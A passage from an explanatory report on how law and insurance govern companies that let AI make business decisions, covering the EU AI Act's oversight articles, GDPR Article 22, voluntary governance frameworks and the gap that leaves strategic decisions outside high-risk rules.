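Insurance covers losses that the other safeguards fail to prevent. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a proposal by John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller for compulsory liability insurance for "self-driving corporations", in which software makes most business decisions. An insurer could refuse cover or charge more if the controls were poor. Enriques and Zetzsche regard compulsory cover as an indirect form of licensing, and ask who would supervise the insurers, given the poor record of auditors and rating agencies. Managers may also take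 less care once the company is insured, so a policy should leave the company to pay the first part of any loss.

### What binds companies today

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems, and Article 26 covers their use. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Main content |
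|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Users must assign competent overseers with real authority, monitor the system and suspend it if they find a serious risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Limits decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person if only a machine makes them |
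| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Limits, approvals, tests and monitoring for AI agents |
| Guides from directors' institutes | Voluntary | Questions and practices for boards |

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A judge might treat well-known guidance, such as that from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, as evidence of what a careful board would have done.

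Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires that a system's design help overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Awareness is a modest goal, since a tired reviewer can know about the bias and still click "approve". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes responsibility for the problem as unevenly divided between a system's provider and the company using it.

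Most strategic decisions fall outside these rules because the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not shareholders' money. The list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes hiring, firing, monitoring workers and scoring a person's credit, but not takeovers, budgets or corporate strategy. Mona's recruitment of baristas in Stockholm would probably count as high-risk once the rules apply, but its napkin orders and Harbour's $200 million purchase would not. The GDPR has a similar gap, since Article 22 protects individuals from automated decisions about them.

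The law will treat software as high-risk if it picks which 20 of a factory's 200 workers should lose their jobs, but probably not if it advises the board to close the factory, even though all 200 would then lose their jobs. The main legal check on that advice is the directors' duty to make up their own minds.
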